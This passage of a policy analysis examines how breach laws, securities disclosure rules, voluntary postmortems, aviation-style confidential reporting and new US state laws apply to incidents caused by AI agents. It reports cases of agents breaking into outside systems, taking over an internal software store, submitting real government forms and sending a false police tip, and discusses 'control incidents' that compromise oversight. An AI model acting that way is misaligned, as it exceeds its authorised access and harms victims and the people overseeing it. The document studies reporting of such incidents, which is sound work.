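The usual worry about breach notices is that people who receive too many stop acting on them (notice fatigue). A RAND survey of about 2,000 American adults (Ablon and colleagues, 2016) gives this only partial support. About a quarter recalled receiving a breach notice in the previous year. Of those, 62 per cent accepted an offer of free credit monitoring, so most did act on the notice. But 44 per cent had already learned of the breach from another source, and only 11 per cent stopped dealing with the company. If few customers leave, companies' fear of losing them won't do much to improve security.

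Many people never get a warning, or don't remember it. Mayer and colleagues (2021) used a public database to show 413 people the breaches that had exposed their email addresses. The participants had been unaware of 74 per cent of those breaches. Some of the breaches probably fell outside any notification law, so this figure doesn't measure how often companies break the rules. The notices that do arrive can be hard to use. Zou and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 notices sent to consumers in Maryland and found most of them difficult to read. In many, the company said only that recipients "might" be affected.

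Compliance is difficult to study because an unreported breach leaves little trace, but some serious violations are known. In 2016, Uber paid $100,000 to hackers who had taken data on 57 million people, and told neither the public nor the authorities for about a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with every state. Booking.com reported a breach to the Dutch authority 22 days late and was fined €475,000. Companies can also choose when to announce a breach within the time the law allows. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) found that listed American firms tended to announce breaches on days when other news was likely to distract investors.

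These studies apply only partly to AI agent incidents. Most of them measure what consumers do after their personal data is stolen. When an agent breaks into a system, the first person who needs to know usually works for an organisation and can read a server log and fix the vulnerability. Prompt notice should be more useful to that person than a letter is to a consumer, though none of these studies measured this. The weaker results on security spending are more relevant, and they give reason to doubt that a duty to notify would by itself make developers much more careful.

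### An agent that reads only statistics

Suppose that a developer's agent gets past the access controls on a health ministry's statistics portal and downloads unpublished totals of prescriptions by region, rather as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. Nobody can work out from the totals who took which medicine. (Very small counts can identify people, so assume that there are none.)

The personal-data laws then require nothing from anyone. The GDPR doesn't apply because the totals are not personal data, and a statute like California's doesn't apply because the totals contain no names. Australia's breach scheme, part of its Privacy Act, also applies only to personal information.

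The cyber-incident laws might apply to the ministry. In an EU country, it could fall under NIS2 as a public body and would then have to decide whether the incident was significant. Copying some tables disrupts nothing, but if the agent could also write files to the server, the ministry might conclude that the intrusion could have caused serious disruption and report it for that reason. In the United States, a federal civilian agency would already have to report a qualifying incident to CISA, while a private hospital company would have to wait for the CIRCIA rule to learn whether it was covered.

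The developer owes no notice under any of these laws. Under both NIS2 and CIRCIA, the party whose system the agent entered must report. NIS2 covers incidents with a significant impact on the provision of an organisation's own services, a test that the Council's June draft would keep. A developer that sells cloud services may be subject to the directive, but its services run normally while its agent is inside someone else's server. CIRCIA places the duty on the company that "experiences" the incident.

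This gap has an innocent explanation. Legislators assumed that the intruder would be a criminal, and nobody expects a burglar to file a report.

Enforcers have had to turn to more general laws. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, and wrote that the company might have violated consumer protection and data-privacy statutes. Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena that month and California's with another in September, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Such investigations can establish what happened, but they begin after an incident has become public, so Services Australia couldn't have learned anything from them in June.

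### If the agent takes personal data

Now suppose the agent downloads a file with patients' names and prescriptions. If the GDPR applies, the ministry must report to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It will probably have to tell the patients too, because leaked health data can do them serious harm. A private clinic in California would have 30 days to write to its patients.

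The developer's position hardly changes. It isn't the controller of the ministry's database, and it doesn't own or license the clinic's records. California's rule for companies that store other people's data also fits poorly. It was written for suppliers that suffer a breach, but here the developer is the unauthorised party that acquired the data.

The ministry's deadline starts only when it becomes "aware" of the intrusion, so if it hasn't noticed the intrusion itself, the start depends on the developer. If 83 days passed first, as in the Medicare case, the ministry could report to the authority on day 86 and still meet its deadline. Patients would have had no warning for those twelve weeks. A short deadline for victims such as the ministry does not prevent this delay.

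Once the developer writes to the ministry, the deadline may start sooner than the ministry expects. In one example in the European guidance, an outsider sends a controller clear evidence of a breach, and the controller counts as aware from then on. OpenAI's email lay unopened at Services Australia for a day and a half. That delay would use up half of a controller's 72 hours, and the Twitter decision suggests that a regulator might not excuse it.

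The developer may also have a copy of the file, because an agent's logs often preserve what it read. If the developer decides to keep the logs and study them, there is a fair but apparently untested argument that it has become a controller of the patients' data in its own right. The GDPR generally requires a controller that did not get the data from the person concerned to inform that person within a month, with exceptions for cases such as disproportionate effort. Patients might then learn of the break-in from that notice. If someone later stole the logs, the developer would more clearly have a breach of its own to report.

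The ministry also needs the logs to judge how much risk the patients face. On its own, it can see only that an unknown party copied the file. The developer may be able to show that the file never left its servers and that it has since deleted the file. That evidence could justify lowering the assessed risk from high to low, and under the EU's planned threshold the ministry would then not have to report the incident even to the authority. No regulator would hear of the case, because the ministry had relied on assurances from the company that caused it.

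The laws also differ when an agent destroys data without copying it, as in the hair salon example. California's statute doesn't apply, because nobody acquired the data. Under the GDPR, the loss is a personal data breach. The software firm, which handles the records for the salon, would have to tell the salon without undue delay, and the salon would have to decide whether the loss put its clients at enough risk to require a report. The model's developer would have no role unless it was also processing the salon's data.

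## What must listed companies tell investors?

A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's server owes no notice under the breach laws, but it may have to tell its own shareholders. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose certain events that affect the value of their shares, and since December 2023 one rule has specifically covered cyber incidents. The rule exists to protect investors, so disclosure depends on the harm to the company, even when others suffer most of the damage.

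### From a break-in to a Form 8-K

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted the rule in July 2023 to make companies' cyber disclosures fuller and more uniform (SEC, 2023). The main duty is in Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events between their regular reports.

Suppose a listed retailer discovers on Monday 2 March that an intruder has been in its ordering system. The retailer must then decide "without unreasonable delay" whether the incident is material. *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, stresses that a company cannot hold back its report because an investigation is still going on. If the retailer decides on Thursday 5 March that the incident is material, it has four business days from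 that decision, not from the discovery, so it must file by Wednesday 11 March.

The form must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* explains that the SEC had planned to ask whether the company had fixed the problem but dropped the idea. If the retailer doesn't yet know some of the required facts, it must say so and amend the form within four business days of learning them. Related intrusions count together, so ten small thefts by one attacker can be material even if no single theft is.

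The Attorney General can postpone a filing by up to 30 days after finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can then extend the delay by up to 30 more days, and by a final 60 in extraordinary national-security cases. According to the consultancy Protiviti, asking for a delay does not stop the deadline. AT&T used the exception in 2024. It learned in April that hackers had copied the call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T filed on 12 July.

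Companies must also describe each year, in Form 10-K, how they manage cyber risks and how their directors and executives oversee them. Haapamäki and Sihvonen's *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* analysed 3,440 of these statements from 2024 alone, so the annual duty produces far more disclosures than Item 1.05 does.

Banking groups want the SEC to repeal its incident rule. In June, *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reported that the same groups were asking Congress to keep a law on sharing threat information confidentially. In January, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K, the body of disclosure rules that contains the definition of a cybersecurity incident. He said he wanted to "avoid compelling the disclosure of immaterial information" (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). So far the SEC has not repealed the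 incident rule, and it apparently has not proposed doing so. The disclosure overhaul it proposed on 13 November concerns executive pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

### When a death is immaterial

The test of materiality comes from two Supreme Court cases. In TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), shareholders had voted on a deal without knowing certain facts about it. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. It set the bar fairly high because it feared that companies would otherwise bury shareholders in an "avalanche" of trivia. Atkins cites this passage in support of his review, according to National Law Review's *SEC Launches Comprehensive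 Review to Reform Regulation S-K* (2026).

In Basic v. Levinson (1988), a company had falsely denied being in merger talks. Because nobody could know at the time whether the talks would succeed, the Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability weighed against its magnitude, "in light of the totality of the company activity". A loss that is material to a small company may therefore be immaterial to a large one.

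Take an invented technology company with a market value of $3 trillion and an annual profit of $120 billion. One of its agents shuts down a hospital's computers for two days, ambulances have to go elsewhere, and a patient dies. The company's lawyers might estimate the costs like this:

| Outcome | Cost if it happens | Chance | Cost × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and compensation | $50 million | Certain | $50 million |
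| Lawsuits and fines | $2 billion | 10% | $200 million |
| Regulators force the product off the market | $20 billion | 1% | $200 million |
| Total | | | $450 million |

The total is about 0.4 per cent of a year's profit and 0.015 per cent of the company's market value, far less than its shares move on an ordinary day. Even the worst outcome would cost shareholders less than 1 per cent of the value of their shares. For a company worth $2 billion, the same death would clearly be material, because it would carry a one-in-ten chance of a bill equal to the company's entire value.

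The SEC expects companies to look beyond the financial figures and consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, as well as the prospect of lawsuits and investigations. A patient's death could well change how customers and regulators see the company. But the death and its effects count only as far as investors would care about them.

### Few filings, and short ones

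Twenty-nine companies had reported a material incident under Item 1.05 by 21 May 2026, according to ComplianceHub, citing a count by the law firm Debevoise. *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a page from the data vendor edgar.tools, lists 71 filings by 48 companies up to June. The two evidently count differently, but either number is a tiny fraction of the several thousand companies the rule covers.

Debevoise counted another 50 filings under Item 8.01, a catch-all for voluntary announcements. In early 2024, many companies filed under Item 1.05 but stated in the same form that the incident had no material effect (Debevoise, 2025). In response, SEC official Erik Gerding asked companies that May to reserve Item 1.05 for material incidents. Since then, few voluntarily announced incidents have led to an Item 1.05 filing. Many of the incidents were probably minor, but outsiders can't easily check because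 each company judges materiality for itself.

Companies gave the bare minimum of detail in the rule's first year, according to Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025). Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found fuller descriptions of affected systems and data in later filings. One reason to be brief is that early detail invites shareholders to ask whether the company could easily have prevented the incident, according to Amy Chang, a researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *How companies describe cyber incidents in SEC filings*.

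Only 12 of the 71 filings in the edgar.tools data gave the date of the materiality decision, and nine of those 12 met the deadline. For the other 59, investors cannot tell when the filing period began.

Share prices react to disclosures of cybersecurity incidents, at least for small companies. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, compared prices on the day before each of 54 filings with prices five trading days after it, and found an average fall of 3.07 per cent. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by an average of 7.49 per cent, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43 per cent, even though those companies had mostly judged the incidents material. The study is crude because it does not subtract movements in the wider market, and it treats UnitedHealth's three filings as three incidents, though they probably all concern one attack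 in 2024.

### SolarWinds and the cost of misleading investors

The SEC's best-known cyber case concerned events from before the rule existed. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software and used it to spy on the company's customers, including US government agencies. The attack came to light in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about how weak the company's security was.

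In July 2024 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims about the company's first filings on the attack. He found that the SEC had judged those filings with hindsight. He allowed fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website to proceed, but the SEC dropped them in November 2025.

The SEC had more success against four companies that hackers had breached through SolarWinds' software. In October 2024 Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast paid about $7 million in total to settle charges that they had played down what happened. Unisys, which paid $4 million of that, had described cyber attacks as a hypothetical risk when, according to the SEC, it knew that intruders had already taken gigabytes of its data. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that much of the missing detail was not material.

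As of May 2026, the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, according to ComplianceHub. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC* expected less aggressive enforcement under Atkins.

In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV tried to use the rule against a company it said it had broken into. It complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, which makes software for lenders, had failed to file a disclosure. The complaint was premature, because the rule did not take effect until the following month. MeridianLink said it had found no sign that the group had reached its production systems.

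### An agent's attack on someone else

Item 1.05 applies to an agent incident only if it counts as a "cybersecurity incident". eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* defines this as something unauthorised that happens "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems" and jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a registrant's systems or the information in them. A registrant is a company that files with the SEC. An agent that attacks outward from its developer's servers arguably meets the first part of the definition.

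The second part excludes most agent incidents, because an agent that reads files on another organisation's server does not normally endanger its developer's systems. A lawyer could argue that "a registrant" means any listed company, so that an attack on another listed company would count, but this is a strained reading of a phrase used twice in one sentence. It also wouldn't cover attacks on Hugging Face, which is a private company, or on an Australian government agency.

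The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception because OpenAI's agents also took over a software store inside its own network. If OpenAI had been listed, that would have been a cybersecurity incident, and the likely investigations and damage to its reputation would have made a fair case that it was material. If OpenAI had decided this on 21 July, the form would have been due on 27 July, six days after its actual announcement. It is also unclear whether the rule would have required OpenAI to disclose the earlier warnings that it published only on 26 August, because Item 1.05 does not require a company to explain why an incident happened or who failed to stop it.

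Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, probably didn't have to make an Item 1.05 filing for investors after its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. The danger was to the three victims, although the lab's computers might count as Alphabet's information systems because the SEC's definition includes equipment that a company uses but doesn't own. Alphabet made a profit of more than $100 billion in 2025, so the direct cost of three break-ins would have to be extraordinary to matter to its shareholders. If one of the victims was a listed company, it might have had to file its own report once it knew about the break-in.

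Silence is generally not securities fraud unless a rule requires disclosure, but a misleading statement can be. If Alphabet had learned of the intrusions and then assured investors that its tests were securely contained, the assurance could have created a liability that silence did not. Merken and Scarcella note that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could also act against a company that conceals known security weaknesses while misrepresenting its AI as safe.

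### Anthropic's prospectus

Item 1.05 will apply to the leading AI developers if they list their shares. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic could be one of three American companies to go public in 2026 valued at more than $1 trillion. It submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, Form S-1, on 1 June and published the public version on 26 October. People who buy shares in the offering can sue the company over a material misstatement or omission in that document without proving that it meant to deceive them.

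An S-1 must list the risks that could hurt an investment in the company. Anthropic's list is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic acknowledges that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warns that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also lists a serious safety incident involving another company's model as a risk.

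Some of what these warnings describe has already happened. Besides the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models had broken into a fourth organisation's system in January 2026. Anthropic says its first search missed this case, and that it found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Given the Unisys settlement, any AI developer that knows its models have entered real systems without permission takes a legal risk if it tells investors only that such intrusions could happen.

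If Anthropic were listed, some agent incidents would probably be material for it that would not be material for Alphabet. Anthropic's main business is selling AI models, and it has no large advertising business to offset the loss of customers who stopped trusting them. The direct costs would still look small, since the $450 million in the hospital example is less than 0.05 per cent of $1 trillion. A developer would decide whether to file mostly by guessing how customers and regulators would react.

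Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for them. This is a fair criticism of the system, although an S-1 is meant for people deciding whether to buy shares. Legal liability gives companies a reason to be accurate in their statements to investors, and anyone can read those statements. Securities law does much less for the owner of a compromised server. Even if OpenAI had been listed when its agent entered the Medicare portal, it would almost certainly not have had to file anything under Item 1.05, and any filing it made would not have had to name Services Australia.

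## What do voluntary postmortems and confidential reporting add?

Companies use breach notices and securities filings to tell people that an incident happened and how it may affect them. These documents rarely explain why it happened, so other companies learn little from them about avoiding the same failure. Software engineers share such lessons by writing postmortems, and airline crews do so by sending confidential reports to an agency that cannot punish them. Both groups do this mostly without being legally required to.

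### Postmortems without blame

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large online services, describes how the company's engineers write a postmortem after a serious failure. They record what happened, what harm it did, how they stopped it, what caused it and what will prevent a repeat. Google decides in advance which events trigger a postmortem, and these include any loss of data, downtime that users notice, problems that require an on-call engineer to step in, and failures that the monitoring tools missed. Senior engineers check the draft, and the team then shares it widely within the company.

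The postmortem is blameless, meaning its writers look for the conditions that allowed the failure and don't accuse any person or team. They assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, because engineers who expect punishment hide problems. In 2014 a Google engineer told a company-wide meeting how his software release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it. Colleagues applauded him and gave him two bonuses. Google credits this culture with fewer outages, though the chapter has no figures to support this.

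Google's sample postmortem, which Medrano Llama (2022) reproduced in a conference talk, describes an invented Shakespeare search engine that fails for 66 minutes after someone discovers a new sonnet. It lists the impact as an estimated 1.21 billion lost queries and the cause as heavy traffic combined with a software fault that appeared when searches failed. The full sample also has a timeline, a section on where the team got lucky, and a list of corrective actions, each with a named owner who is responsible for the repair rather than the failure.

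A real example is the preliminary report that Microsoft published in November 2026, after its email service had faltered worldwide for most of a day. According to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), Microsoft attributed the disruption to three problems that coincided: a hidden defect in a fix from July, a surge of traffic, and nearly 14 per cent of capacity being offline for an unrelated reason. Microsoft also explained that its load tests had missed the defect partly because they had focused on weaker hardware.

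A statutory notice would have contained much less. California's breach law requires no notice when nobody acquires personal data. NIS2 can require a final report that states the cause, but the report goes to an authority, and other companies may never see it. The detail about hardware is useful mainly to those companies, which can check whether their own tests would miss the same problem.

OpenAI's agents took over the company's internal software store before they attacked Hugging Face, and that takeover was grounds for a postmortem by Google's criteria. The leaders of the response could have learned from a written review about the agents' message board, which other staff had already found. But OpenAI restarted its cyber tests within days, so a review would have helped only if the company had waited for it.

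Blamelessness also has a limit when an incident harms outsiders. Hugging Face loses nothing if OpenAI doesn't name the engineer who let a test continue, but it would lose something if OpenAI treated itself, as a company, as blameless.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this accident.

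The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the system, and NASA has run it since April 1976. The FAA wanted a neutral recipient because it expected people to report more freely to someone other than their regulator. Anyone may file a report, including mechanics, cabin crew, air traffic controllers and drone operators. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026.

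Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one of them may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It removes anything else that could identify the people involved, and later destroys the original. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody's confidentiality has been breached since NASA began running the system.

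Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction on 2 March and descends 1,000 feet too low, and a controller sees this on radar and tells the FAA. The FAA cannot ask NASA for the pilot's report or use it as evidence. It can still use the radar data to find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend his or her licence if the pilot can show, with the stamped strip, that he or she reported the event to NASA by 12 March. The ten-day limit runs from the violation, or from when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

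The waiver also requires that the mistake was inadvertent, that the FAA has not found another violation by the same person in the previous five years, and that the event does not reveal that the person is unqualified. It does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and crime reports to the Justice Department. The FAA receives both kinds of report with the names included.

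This protection is for individuals. Airlines and manufacturers can use a separate programme, under which the FAA forgoes civil penalties if a company reports and corrects its own violations.

### What the reports have changed

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It received 106,087 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, put the average for 2025 at 11,000 a month. ASRS has now received more than 2.3 million reports in total. NASA has used them to issue more than 8,150 safety alerts to airports, manufacturers and others who can fix a problem, about one for every 280 reports.

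Some alerts led to small fixes that anyone can trace. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. Another alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed the same holding pattern (the loop that waiting aircraft fly) in different directions. The FAA planned to correct them within weeks or months.

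NASA's larger claims are harder to check. It says the reports considerably influenced the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical stages of a flight, and contributed to the origins of collision-avoidance equipment. Accident investigations had raised the same concerns, so it is hard to tell how much the reports added. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

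The system has other weaknesses. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify reports, and the FAA's *Business Rules* says that less than 20 per cent of them enter the database. NASA also cannot order anyone to fix a reported problem. The number of reports doesn't show whether flying is getting safer. When reports to a similar programme for charter operators fell in 2025, its organisers could not tell whether safety had improved or staff had simply reported less.

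### The end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

Confidential reports work best for small errors that many people make. For rare, serious cyber incidents, the United States tried something closer to a crash investigation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, whose first members joined in February 2022, brought officials and private experts together to work out what had gone wrong and publish the lessons.

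The US Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews, on a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, on the hacking group Lapsus$, and on a break-in at Microsoft. The Microsoft review, in April 2024, concluded that a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company had let hackers linked to China into senior American officials' email, a conclusion few companies would write about themselves.

The board still depended on voluntary cooperation, since it had no power to subpoena documents. It could review only incidents that the president, the homeland security secretary or the head of CISA assigned to it. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman, objected that nothing prevented conflicts of interest, which was a fair concern because some members came from the industry the board was judging.

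In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board while the board was partway through a review of Chinese hacking of American telephone networks. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the memo, which cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". Senators asked for the board's return that May, according to Senator Warner's office (2025), but it still had no members in November 2026.

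The government therefore had no standing board to investigate when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI arranged its own outside review. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, judges that voluntary investigations of such incidents produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. Similarly, after the November outages, Microsoft, the FAA and the National Security Agency each explained its own failure. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, called explanations of this kind self-serving, though perhaps accurate.

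### What exists for AI

The AI Incident Database, which began in 2018, deliberately copies aviation's practice of recording failures. Members of the public send in press reports, and editors sort them into incidents. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, counted 547 incidents in it by September 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news coverage, largely automatically. Because both rely on news coverage, neither could have listed the Medicare access before Australia's prime minister announced it.

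McGregor, the database's founder, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he reports that after eight years they have not done so to the extent he hoped. He mainly blames liability, because a company that documents harm may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff. Many companies do keep bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes under names that carry less legal risk. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. That would make each company's own products safer, but it would not warn other companies about shared hazards, such as the mountain in the TWA case.

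AI developers also share some information privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities such as offensive hacking and autonomy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot, and they may use this information only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements, but it names none of them.

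The incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt that the channel worked when it was needed. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's public announcement, although both companies belonged to the Forum and OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. The agreement may not have covered such a case, because an agent's ability to hack is a "capability of concern", but a badly sealed test environment doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories.

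Before the first American state law on the subject took effect, AI companies had made few formal commitments to report incidents. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Anthropic had promised to notify the American government if a model needed protections above a certain level, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. Both commitments depended on a model's capabilities rather than on incidents it had caused. The institute also credited Anthropic and OpenAI with regular public reports, but these mostly described criminals and governments misusing the companies' models, which is easier to disclose than a company's own failures.

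The newer *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, deals with agents directly. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight, whether or not an outsider is affected. It defines near misses separately. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

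Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the guidance also creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It is too early to know whether companies will use them. Singapore's prime minister also proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents in October, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

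### Candour and its costs

Voluntary accounts can include details that breach and securities laws don't require, such as Anthropic's description of what its models wrote in their chains of thought before they broke into real systems. A company can also report events that fall below every legal threshold. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had been told to complete a practice copy of an American government form, but found and submitted the real form when the copy failed to load. Hoefer reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

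Such accounts can also be fast, but not reliably. OpenAI told the public about Hugging Face quickly but was slow to tell Services Australia about the Medicare access.

Supporters also expect voluntary reporting to build a habit of candour, even when the news is bad. Anthropic is the best example so far. It reported the intrusions in the summer, then disclosed the visa applications and other unintended actions in October. But one company's conduct over a few months is weak evidence of a habit, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares for part of that time.

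The main objection is that companies choose what to disclose. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. The company at fault also writes the account, and OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident omitted the early warnings.

Disclosing an incident can also leave a company worse off than staying silent. Another of Anthropic's October disclosures concerned a model that had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and in early October told the police, who criticised the company for taking about two months. The complaint was reasonable, but a developer that never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose and so would have faced no complaint.

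The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary scheme can trigger a duty to report. Aviation suggests that voluntary and mandatory reporting can coexist. The FAA states that filing a report with NASA does not remove any existing duty to report, and crews still send NASA about 10,000 reports a month.

### Why aviation's system is hard to copy

ASRS rests on arrangements that AI mostly lacks.

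| What aviation has | Where AI stands |
|---|---|
| A recipient that cannot punish the reporter | The Forum belongs to the developers; the new federal channels are untested |
| A waiver of specified penalties | GovAI is still recommending pilots |
| Compulsory reporting and investigation of accidents | First reporting laws, with narrow definitions; no standing investigator in the United States |
| Regulators, airports and manufacturers that act on alerts | No settled way to turn one developer's lesson into another's repair |
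| Fifty years of kept promises | No comparable record |

Governments could create most of these, given time, but they would find it harder to reproduce the pilot's fear of discovery. The pilot who descended too low values the waiver because a controller was watching on radar and the FAA might have heard about it anyway. A developer whose agent breaks into a stranger's server has less to fear, since the victim may notice nothing, as in Anthropic's cases. As long as discovery is that unlikely, staying silent can look safer than reporting, even with a generous waiver. Developers would have more reason to report if victims monitored their systems better or if outsiders had a right to inspect developers' logs.

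Anonymity would also be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots misjudge an altitude, so a report without a name could be about any of them, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If one of OpenAI's responders had been able to report the agents' message board to an AI version of ASRS in late June, competitors might still have recognised the company, even with the names removed. Unlike pilots, responders have no licence that a regulator could let them keep. They risk being fired or sued by their employer, so an AI scheme would have to protect staff from their own company.

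Even a report that people could trace to OpenAI might have been worthwhile, because it could have prompted Anthropic to check its own logs almost four weeks sooner.

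## What do US state laws and federal proposals require?

California, New York and Illinois have passed the first US laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents to the government. Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and state officials concluded that it did not require a report. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027 and define a reportable incident the same way, so they probably would not have required a report either.

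### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York then replaced an earlier version of its own law with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The final text adopts some of California's key definitions but sets a much shorter reporting deadline, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The third law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), passed by 52 votes to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

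All three laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. Deployers have no duty to report. The software firm in the hair salon example would be exempt, as would a contractor that runs tests for a developer. States can fine only "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine.

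| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | A decision that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
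| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use of the model | Same | Same |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; officials may share reports within government | Same | Same |
| Anonymised public-sector summary | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |
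| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

A complete report could be four sentences long. The developer may amend it after learning more but doesn't have to, whereas Europe's NIS2 requires reporting in stages. These laws also don't require the developer to tell the affected third party about the incident. A first fine of $1 million would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to be fined.

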